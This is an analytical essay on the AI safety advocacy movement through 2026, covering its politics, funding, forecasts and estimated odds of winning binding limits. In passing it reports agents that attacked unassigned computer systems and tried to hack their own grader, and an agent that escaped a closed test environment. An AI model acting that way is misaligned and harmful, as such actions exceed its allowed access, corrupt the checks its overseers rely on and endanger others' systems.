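AI safety advocacy is the only one of the eight movements whose outcome is still unknown. Many of its supporters most fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. By December 2026 the movement had won a few binding laws, mostly about disclosure. The heads of several leading AI companies had also said publicly that progress should be slower or limited, but no law required the companies to slow down.

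Eliezer Yudkowsky and a handful of other writers and researchers were discussing this risk by the early 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a much wider audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. By 2024 the movement had some wins in government. President Biden had signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, Britain had set up an institute to test models, and the European Union had passed its AI Act. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, these successes proved fragile. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and by the end of that year the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act.

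The demand for a pause dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, but none did.

### Experts, protesters and allies

The AI safety movement has always had more experts than protesters. Its researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and many of them work for the companies that build the systems. Its policy groups draft bills and brief officials. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, concluded in 2025 that most of this advocacy was slow and cut off from the wider public.

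The protest groups are small. PauseAI campaigns for a pause and bars its members from breaking the law, while Stop AI opposes ever building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 a few activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because an earlier one-day protest had seemed too easy to ignore. That November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, and both protest groups condemned violence. Transformer reports that the head of PauseAI's American branch once explained the low turnout by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

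Many more people campaign about AI for other reasons. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over it, parents have sued chatbot companies over harm to their children, and residents fight data centres over water use and electricity bills. Such campaigns can supply votes for regulation, but residents who want a data centre built elsewhere may not care how capable its models are.

These groups want very different things.

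| Demand | Main supporters | Cost to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Policy groups, state legislators | Small |
| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic's chief executive | Some secrecy and staff time |
| Slow down, or stop at agreed levels until safeguards are ready | Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI | Sales, and possibly a lead over rivals |
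| Pause the most powerful models | PauseAI | Much of their expected growth |
| Never build superintelligence | Stop AI | The purpose of several of the companies |

Disclosure changes how companies behave, but a permanent ban on superintelligence is close to a displacement goal, because some of these companies exist to build it.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

By the summer of 2026, the most prominent advocates of caution worked for the AI companies. In July, 1,171 of these companies' employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* left open when to use those tools. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

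Few people outside the industry noticed until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. By 13 September the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). By 25 September they had 173 million (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*), so nearly all the views came in the first five days. Fewer people than that saw the posts, because one person can view a post several times.

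Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and a few days after the resignation he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic.

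Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

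Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs fourteen years after the first warning about them. The AI executives accepted the warning about AI much sooner, but they promised far less than DuPont did.

### The backlash

Opponents of regulation responded within days by calling the advocates doomers, accusing them of being woke, and linking them to effective altruism. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

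Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group and sympathises with the advocates, tried to find out who was behind the criticism. He collected over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-funded political groups. This is good evidence that people with money at stake spread the criticism, but weaker evidence that they coordinated it, since critics will respond to such a widely read news story at the same time even without coordinating. Because Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing the criticism, his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. Some of the most active accounts had none that he could find.

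Some critics also raised substantive objections, which a person could hold without industry funding. Writing in Reason, Matthew Petti argued that limits on AI research would leave the technology in the hands of a few unaccountable companies and deprive the public of knowledge about AI and tools to defend against its misuse. Petti also questioned assumptions behind the fear of AI, such as that self-improving AI would improve explosively, or that greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human resistance.

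### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

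They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward about a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

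perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word (in practice, the right piece of a word) a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If the chance is one in four, the perplexity is 4, so lower scores mean better predictions. A limit would forbid scores below a certain level.

Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, though. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models this way. Arms control ran into the same problem when the SALT I agreement capped missile launchers in 1972 and both superpowers then put more warheads on each missile.

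Choosing a measure may be easier than setting and enforcing the limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies that the government cannot enforce. He signed it even though he had dismissed the movement's main fear in his "hoax" post only days before. His motives may have had little to do with extinction, since governments also worry about cyberattacks and losing secrets.

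### The November midterms

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. So did Brockman and his wife, becoming major funders of the campaign for lighter rules in the same year that Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

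AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) to influence whether one candidate, Alex Bores, won. Bores, a New York legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He lost his congressional primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then became much more cautious. When Sledge wrote in late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

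The table combines figures from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Spent by the side that wants lighter rules | Spent by the side that wants stronger ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (Democratic primary) | $8.1m against Bores | $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m for Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
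| Montana 1st | $0.59m for Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $0.51m for Buckhout (R), in the primary | $0.61m against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | $0.26m for Moskowitz (D) | $0.86m for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $0.96m for Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | – | $0.60m against Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $0.27m for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

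In these eight races, the side that wanted lighter rules put 59 per cent of its money into races where it got the result it wanted, compared with only 8 per cent for the other side. Without the Bores primary, the figures are 4 per cent and 45 per cent. Because one race can reverse the comparison, it is very weak evidence of which side is stronger. The amounts also vary by source. For example, White reports $4.1 million of AI money in South Carolina, while Sataua reports $4.8 million.

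Party affiliation explains the general-election results better than AI money does. Democrats won six of the seven, in a year when they took control of Congress, and both networks backed Republicans who lost. Leading the Future also spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. It finished with just over $20 million, which it can spend on future elections.

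The clearest result was on data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The Democrat who won in South Carolina had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats across the country.

### What people tell pollsters

Public opinion leans towards regulation. In Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, found in 2025 that 72 per cent of people would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent in 2023. Transformer reports Ipsos data showing that people around the world increasingly doubt that AI companies behave fairly and ethically. In the United States, Sledge describes a backlash in both parties over data centres and the threat to jobs.

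The wording matters because respondents can tell a pollster that laws would make them feel more comfortable without committing to anything. They may also be thinking of jobs or schools and have no opinion on superintelligence.

None of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over AI, and support for the nuclear freeze was weak on this point. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that the issue gained more importance with the public in one week that September than in the whole previous year, but an issue can rise quickly and still rank well below prices or health care. The elections showed that many people will vote against a data centre near their homes, but not that many will desert a candidate over the risk of losing control of AI.

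### What is binding

| Measure | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Binding | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025; the EU moved to delay other parts |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Binding | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Binding | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
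| Government testing institutes | Mostly voluntary for companies | Set up in Britain, the United States and elsewhere |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Signed on 29 September |
| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary | Anthropic has committed itself |
| Company safety policies | Voluntary, apart from duties to publish them | Companies can rewrite them |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal only | No first limit yet |

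California's AI safety law requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. But each company writes its own plan, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is little for companies that spend billions on computers. So far, the law has probably been most useful for giving officials and journalists published commitments to hold companies to.

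Congress could override these state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but pre-emption is still disputed. Amodei took a position on it in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. He argues that the law should set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas and companies would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the danger is much greater than Amodei does, agrees with him about states and liability.

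Companies sometimes act without a law. In September, after an AI agent got out of a closed test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", in the company's words (quoted by Constantin). The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while and survive, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to start again.

### Forecasts so far

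Advocates and sceptics have both made forecasts with dates on them.

| Forecast | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology before 2015 | Yudkowsky, 1999 | Wrong |
| AI reads scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Wrong at five years; hospitals still train radiologists |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: under 8% likely | Paul Christiano, 2022 | It happened in July 2025 |
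| The same: over 16% likely | Yudkowsky, 2022 | It happened in July 2025 |
| No AI gets As on Bryan Caplan's economics exams before 2029 | Caplan, 2023 | Wrong within three months |
| A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet in 6–12 months | Amodei, September 2026 | Due by September 2027 |
| AI ends the world before 2030 | Yudkowsky, in a 2017 bet with Caplan | Due on 1 January 2030 |

Hinton's forecast about radiologists counts less against the movement than Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology, because Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, became one of the movement's best-known advocates only in 2023.

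Forecasts of AI capabilities, by contrast, mostly underestimated progress. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected slower progress in mathematics than Yudkowsky did. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Christiano scores at least 0.85 and Yudkowsky at most 0.71, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Both men were worried about AI, but both thought the mathematical result unlikely. Caplan, an economist who doubts that AI will end the world, did worse, because he had bet that AI would not get an A within six years and GPT-4 got one in March 2023.

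These are only a few forecasts, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones. But they fit the record of recent years, in which AI has often reached a skill well before most people expected. This supports the advocates on one point, since their case depended on AI becoming very capable, and many sceptics said it would not.

It does not show that capable AI will cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction at about 10 per cent. Reason gives his deadline as the next decade and paddo as this one, which could differ by six years. Either way, survival would hardly test the claim. Suppose you think it equally likely that the true risk is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. People survive 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, so after ten safe years you should still give the higher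 figure a probability of

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent

If the forecast came true, nobody would survive to score it. Amodei's warning about a swarm is easier to check because it concerns damage that people could survive and measure. But he said only that a swarm "could" be capable of such damage, and if a year passed without any, he could still say that companies had taken more care.

Smaller incidents are better evidence for now. The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did roughly what safety researchers had warned capable agents might do, which makes the warning more believable. But the agents did little damage, and it is hard to know how the harm from such faults grows as models improve.

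### Whose money

The most damaging charge against the movement is that it depends on the companies it wants to restrain. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes this charge against effective altruists, who have funded much of the movement. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Many safety researchers work for AI companies or may want to. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained in 2025 that some people in the movement still saw certain AI companies as the good guys.

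Karpf makes a related objection to Amodei's essay. By September 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two straight quarters, and was preparing to go public. A company in that position may gain from a general slowdown, because its rivals will find it harder to catch up. Mowshowitz has a different complaint. Anthropic says it is starting a "race to the top" in safety, but that requires it to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, which he thinks pushes its competitors to move faster.

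The movement's defenders reply that Anthropic's donation came with a condition that nobody spend it on elections. They also note that METR, an evaluator that Amodei suggested for work inside companies, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Johnston argues that the other side has at least as much money and a more obvious stake in the outcome. Defenders also argue that a company that only wanted to protect its profits would be unlikely to ask to stay liable for the harm it causes, or to defend the right of fifty states to regulate it.

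That last reply is the strongest, but it doesn't settle much about the movement as a whole. Even a sincere donor can make a group slower to criticise it, and the groups that most need the money can least risk losing it. Coxon could say what he did partly because he was giving up the job. Anthropic has called for limits while it is ahead, when they would hurt it least. If a rival overtakes it, people will be able to see whether it still supports limits.

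## What the record implies for AI safety's prospects

Judging by the record of past reform movements, AI safety advocates' demands differ in their chances of success. The table applies the most useful predictors of success to three of them.

| Predictor | Disclosure and outside audits | Binding limits on development | Halt to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited goals | Yes | Partly | No |
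| Allies with power over the decision | State legislators, and the president for voluntary audits | Some company heads, but not the president | Sponsors of bills in the United States and Britain |
| A crisis | Not needed so far | Would probably help | Probably essential |
| Divided opponents | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Cheap substitutes | Not needed | None | None |

The other predictors hardly separate the demands. The movement has capable expert groups and quarrels over tactics whichever demand it presses.

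### Disclosure and outside audits

California and New York have already partly met this demand. Its success now depends on whether the rules last and change anything. The closest historical case is Fair Trade, in which companies paid an outsider to confirm that they met a standard.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies that signed Trump's accord have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

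The accord also doesn't say who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it leaves qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest undefined. A company could keep its promise by having the firm that helped design its safety controls audit them, within a scope narrow enough to miss the main risks. Another auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless firms could undercut careful ones. The gap they describe is real, though both writers work for firms that sell audits and might gain from stricter rules.

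The government can also compromise a watchdog. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials asked staff of the federal AI testing centre, an independent part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Staff who report to the White House may find it hard to publish results that embarrass the president.

The comparison to Fair Trade would no longer hold if audits became compulsory, because a company can't opt out of a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. But a law that required audits and let each company choose its auditor would leave most of the Fair Trade problem in place.

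Reversal has already happened once, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Seventeen months later, he brought back safety reviews of new models as a voluntary scheme, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026).

Capture is still the more likely failure. Audits cost AI companies little and create a profession of auditors who will lobby to keep them. That should help audits last, but it won't necessarily keep them strict, because auditors can earn fees from easy audits too.

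### Binding limits on development

Ozone protection is the best precedent for a limit that officials can tighten as they learn more. Few companies make the most advanced AI, just as few made CFCs. Some of the AI companies' leaders would accept a limit that also bound their rivals, which was DuPont's position on CFCs in 1986.

Restrictions would cost AI companies more than the phase-out of CFCs cost chemical makers. DuPont could give up CFCs cheaply and sell the replacements, but an AI company has no substitute for a better model, and its investors have paid for growth. Compliance would also be harder to check. Air samples exposed illegal CFC-11 production, but no equally simple measurement shows what a company is training.

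If a limit passes, the most likely failure is a later reversal. Congress would probably act after a frightening incident, and the law would keep costing the companies money after voters had forgotten why they wanted it. Some industry supporters might also turn against the limit once it kept them behind a rival. Pierre du Pont changed sides on Prohibition, though for different reasons. A limit that regulators could relax without repeal might survive these pressures better than Prohibition's rigid ban did.

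### A halt to superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Food & Water Watch's *Congress* petition supports. The campaign also wants a pause on advanced AI until adequate safety mechanisms exist. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a similar bill in Britain.

A ban on superintelligence most resembles the nuclear freeze, which was also easy to explain and would have applied to rival powers at the same time. But the freeze concerned weapons that governments already owned and that had destroyed two cities. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a ban would not require anyone to give it up, but its supporters cannot point to a comparable disaster.

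AI safety advocates also have far fewer people. The nuclear freeze movement brought nearly a million marchers to New York, whereas PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300. That last figure comes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which also describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab. The trial gave 3,467 British adults material about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. The material about extinction moved them least, scoring 14 out of 100.

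The most likely way for AI safety advocacy to fail is that public pressure fades. Reagan's arms talks gave Americans worried about nuclear war a reason to stop campaigning, and voluntary audits could do the same for people worried about AI.

### An estimate with the working shown

The estimate below is for a binding American limit on how capable AI models may become. Like Gamson's measure, it covers the campaign and its aftermath, with no fixed deadline. It uses odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

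odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Of the groups Gamson studied, 26 won and 27 lost, so the starting odds of success are 26 ÷ 27, or 0.96. Each predictor multiplies those odds by more than 1 if it helps and by less than 1 if it hurts. The starting odds come from a count, but every other number in the table is a judgement that readers can replace if they disagree.

| Step | Reason | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
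| Starting odds | Gamson's 53 groups | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Missing losers | Groups that lost left fewer records, though AI safety will leave plenty either way | × 0.67 | × 0.8 | × 1 |
| Cost to opponents | Limits threaten much of the companies' growth, and there is no substitute | × 0.25 | × 0.4 | × 0.6 |
| Allies | Some company heads want limits, but the president calls the main fear a hoax | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
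| A crisis | A serious incident could force a decision | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| Rival countries | Congress may fear that China would not stop | × 0.5 | × 0.65 | × 0.8 |
| Final odds | | 0.08 | 0.36 | 1.39 |
| Probability | | 7% | 26% | 58% |

The low column uses the most pessimistic assumption on all five points and the high column the most optimistic, so a figure near the middle is more likely than one near either end. However, the table treats Gamson's 49 per cent as exact. Replacing that figure with the ends of its range, 36 and 62 per cent, widens the result to between 4 and 70 per cent. The steps also overlap, because a crisis would probably bring in new allies.

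A different reference class moves the answer a long way. Policy changed on about 40 per cent of the Washington lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed for four years, sometimes in a direction reformers disliked. If half of those changes went the reformers' way, the starting rate is 20 per cent and the odds are 0.25. There is no need to correct for lost archives, so the middle column gives

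0.25 × 0.4 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.65 ≈ 0.12

or about 10 per cent. Many of those issues already had rich opponents, so the adjustment for cost may count the same obstacle twice. Without it the answer is about 23 per cent.

A halt to superintelligence would cost opponents much more, has no leading company as an ally, and would require other countries to stop too. If we start from Gamson's groups and apply factors of 0.15 for cost, 1 for allies and 0.5 for rival countries, the middle estimate falls to about 6 per cent. That figure is especially uncertain because nobody has a reliable count of how often groups with displacement goals win.

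### Does restraint always fail?

Some people would give binding limits almost no chance, because they think societies never hold back a useful technology for long. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, argues this in *The Coming Wave*, writing that "proliferation is the default" for technologies that spread through the whole economy. The Ottoman Empire went without a printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, but both eventually gave way.

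In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison replies that the Ottoman delay lasted centuries, so even if every technology spreads eventually, a government may be able to hold one back for as long as it needs. Harrison also thinks electricity and the printing press are the wrong comparison, because scattered inventors developed them, whereas a few huge companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between states. A better comparison would be technologies with similar money and politics behind them, and people have restrained several of those.

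For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the probability of the outcome.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels a test in Sweden of equipment for dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan turns towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
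| Countries ban CFC sprays in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

Harrison, who has joined AI protests, acknowledges that these are one person's guesses after a few hours on each case. The original method measured the protesters' influence by subtracting the chance of restraint without protest from 100 per cent. A commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this exaggerated their influence, because restraint was not necessarily certain even with protest. Harrison then changed the definition and some of the text.

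The list can't give a success rate, because Harrison searched for cases of restraint, but it does show that restraint can succeed. Money alone did not decide these cases. Restraint came about even though American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and energy companies stood to gain about €73 billion in extra profit from a 2010 law extending the life of German reactors.

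The harder objection is that most of these successes were local. Europe grows hardly any genetically modified crops, but American farmers plant more than 70 million hectares of them. Germany closed its reactors while France planned more. A European who dislikes modified maize gains something from a European ban, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as advocates fear, building it anywhere would threaten people even in countries that had banned it. Another commenter, Michael Dello, noted that people had already used most of the technologies on the list before restricting them. Restricting superintelligence only after people have used it may be too late.

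Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that such cases are surprisingly common in history and include some technologies that people at the time thought inevitable. The Soviet Union dropped a plan for a national computer network, and the United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft. Technologies that were never built leave little trace, so historians probably undercount cases of restraint, much as they undercount failed protest groups.

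Many of these projects may have ended because they were expensive or didn't work, and Maas says many of the cases need further study. An atomic bomber earned nothing until it flew, whereas AI companies can sell each improved model on the way to the next, so they would give up much more revenue by stopping halfway.

Nuclear weapons are a better test, since they clearly work. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 programmes, but only ten countries built the weapons, so about 70 per cent stopped short of building them. Starting from that rate, the middle adjustments for cost, allies, crisis and rivals would put the chance of binding limits at about 52 per cent. But the 70 per cent rate describes individual countries' decisions to hold back, and ten exceptions would be far too many for a ban on superintelligence. The middle estimate for binding limits therefore ranges from 10 to 52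 per cent, depending on the reference class.

### Years instead of decades

Even a movement that would eventually win may not have enough time. The next table starts from the March 2023 demand for a pause and adds the time that earlier movements took.

| Earlier success | Years it took | Same interval from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on CFC sprays | 4 | 2027 |
| Montreal Protocol | 13 | 2036 |
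| Abolition of the British slave trade | 20 | 2043 |
| Prohibition, from the founding of the Anti-Saloon League | 26 | 2049 |
| End of slavery and apprenticeship in the West Indies | 51 | 2074 |

Forecasts of AI progress cover much shorter periods. In his 2023 book, Suleyman expected what he calls artificial capable intelligence within five years, or by about 2028. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents that could take over the internet covers the period to September 2027. Transformer makes the same comparison with antislavery and concludes that two decades would be too slow for anyone who thinks human-level AI is imminent.

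Suppose the 26 per cent estimate covers twenty years and the chance is the same every year. The chance of a binding limit by the end of 2030 would then be

1 − 0.74^(4/20) ≈ 6 per cent

Political opportunities come in bursts, and a bad incident could produce a law within months. European opinion turned against genetically modified crops between 1996 and 1999, although nobody had shown that they caused a disaster. The starting date is also debatable. Counting from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 brings the twenty-year mark forward to 2034. Still, only the spray-can ban fits comfortably within the shortest forecasts, and it was a partial measure in one country where cheap alternatives were already on sale.

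A law passed after people had permanently lost control of AI would help nobody, whereas the ozone layer can recover over several decades even when governments act late. Anyone who takes that risk seriously should give extra weight to measures that can pass quickly, even modest ones. But a modest measure could also calm the public and so weaken the campaign, which is roughly what happened to the nuclear freeze. Advocates would also lose credibility if they insisted on a deadline that then passed without incident. The forecasts could be wrong, and the campaign might need that credibility for another twenty years.

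A movement can also seem to be fading when it has succeeded. Bioethicists stopped being outsiders when hospitals and medical schools hired them. If AI companies employ the safety movement's researchers and adopt its tests, its organisations may shrink because other people now do the work. Observers can distinguish this absorption from capture by looking at companies' decisions. A safety team that can delay a profitable release has probably brought the movement's ideas into the company, but the company may have adopted only the movement's vocabulary if the team never changes a release date.

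A movement's fading also doesn't show that its warning was false. Movements lose supporters because a war starts, the money runs out or a president reassures the public, and none of these affects whether the danger is real. If movements with true warnings fade as often as those with false ones, fading isn't evidence either way. The campaigns against the slave trade and CFCs both went quiet for years before they won. A failed forecast, however, does count against the reasoning behind the warning.

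### Insiders or a mass movement

Advocates disagree about whether more members would help. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that quiet work through officials and company staff no longer produces results, and that advocates should join people who are angry about jobs, children's safety and data centres. In a poll it cites, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

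Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people warning about AI need allies with votes, because AI companies will always have more money. He says Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* quotes a similar conclusion from Amba Kak, one of the directors of the institute, which had concentrated on government policy.

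In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab says such a movement would need shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. In June 2025 it found that grievances about AI were scattered, and it saw no trigger event and no leader comparable to Greta Thunberg. Coxon's resignation has since drawn enormous attention to the subject, but no disaster has made the danger obvious. Attention is also easier to get than members, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington.

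Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the best case against a mass movement. Useful AI policy changes with the technology, but members of a movement tend to treat a change in its demands as betrayal. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending a limit that companies passed long ago. The Townsend Plan had similar trouble with its demand for a $200 pension.

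Leicht also expects capture from below. A campaign that recruits people through their dislike of technology companies may end up campaigning on that dislike, because it is more popular than worries about losing control of AI. Opponents could also dismiss real public concern as manufactured by wealthy donors. Leicht thinks the ban on state AI laws failed in the Senate in 2025 partly because the opposition to it was so plainly grassroots.

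Protest can also help moderates by making their demands look reasonable. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with drawing attention to home insulation, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes. Leicht replies that this works only if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, and in AI safety the same funders may support both. The risk of being linked to radicals became concrete in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but its opponents could still use the connection against it.

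Leicht prefers narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which represents young people and has worked on laws against sexual images of children. This seems the right model for disclosure and audits, where a few well-informed allies can get a bill through and mass support adds little. It looks much weaker for binding limits, which would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal. Few legislators will impose that cost unless they fear losing their seats.

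The historical cases mostly favour combining political influence with public pressure, as long as each side has something the other lacks. Wilberforce had no mass movement behind him in the late 1790s, while the nuclear freeze campaign had public support but no president on its side. In the one clear test so far, a new ally has not changed the subject, as some feared it would. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has taken up the proposed ban on superintelligence without altering it. A harder test will come when Congress offers a bill that restricts data centres but not what companies train inside them.

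### Signs to watch for

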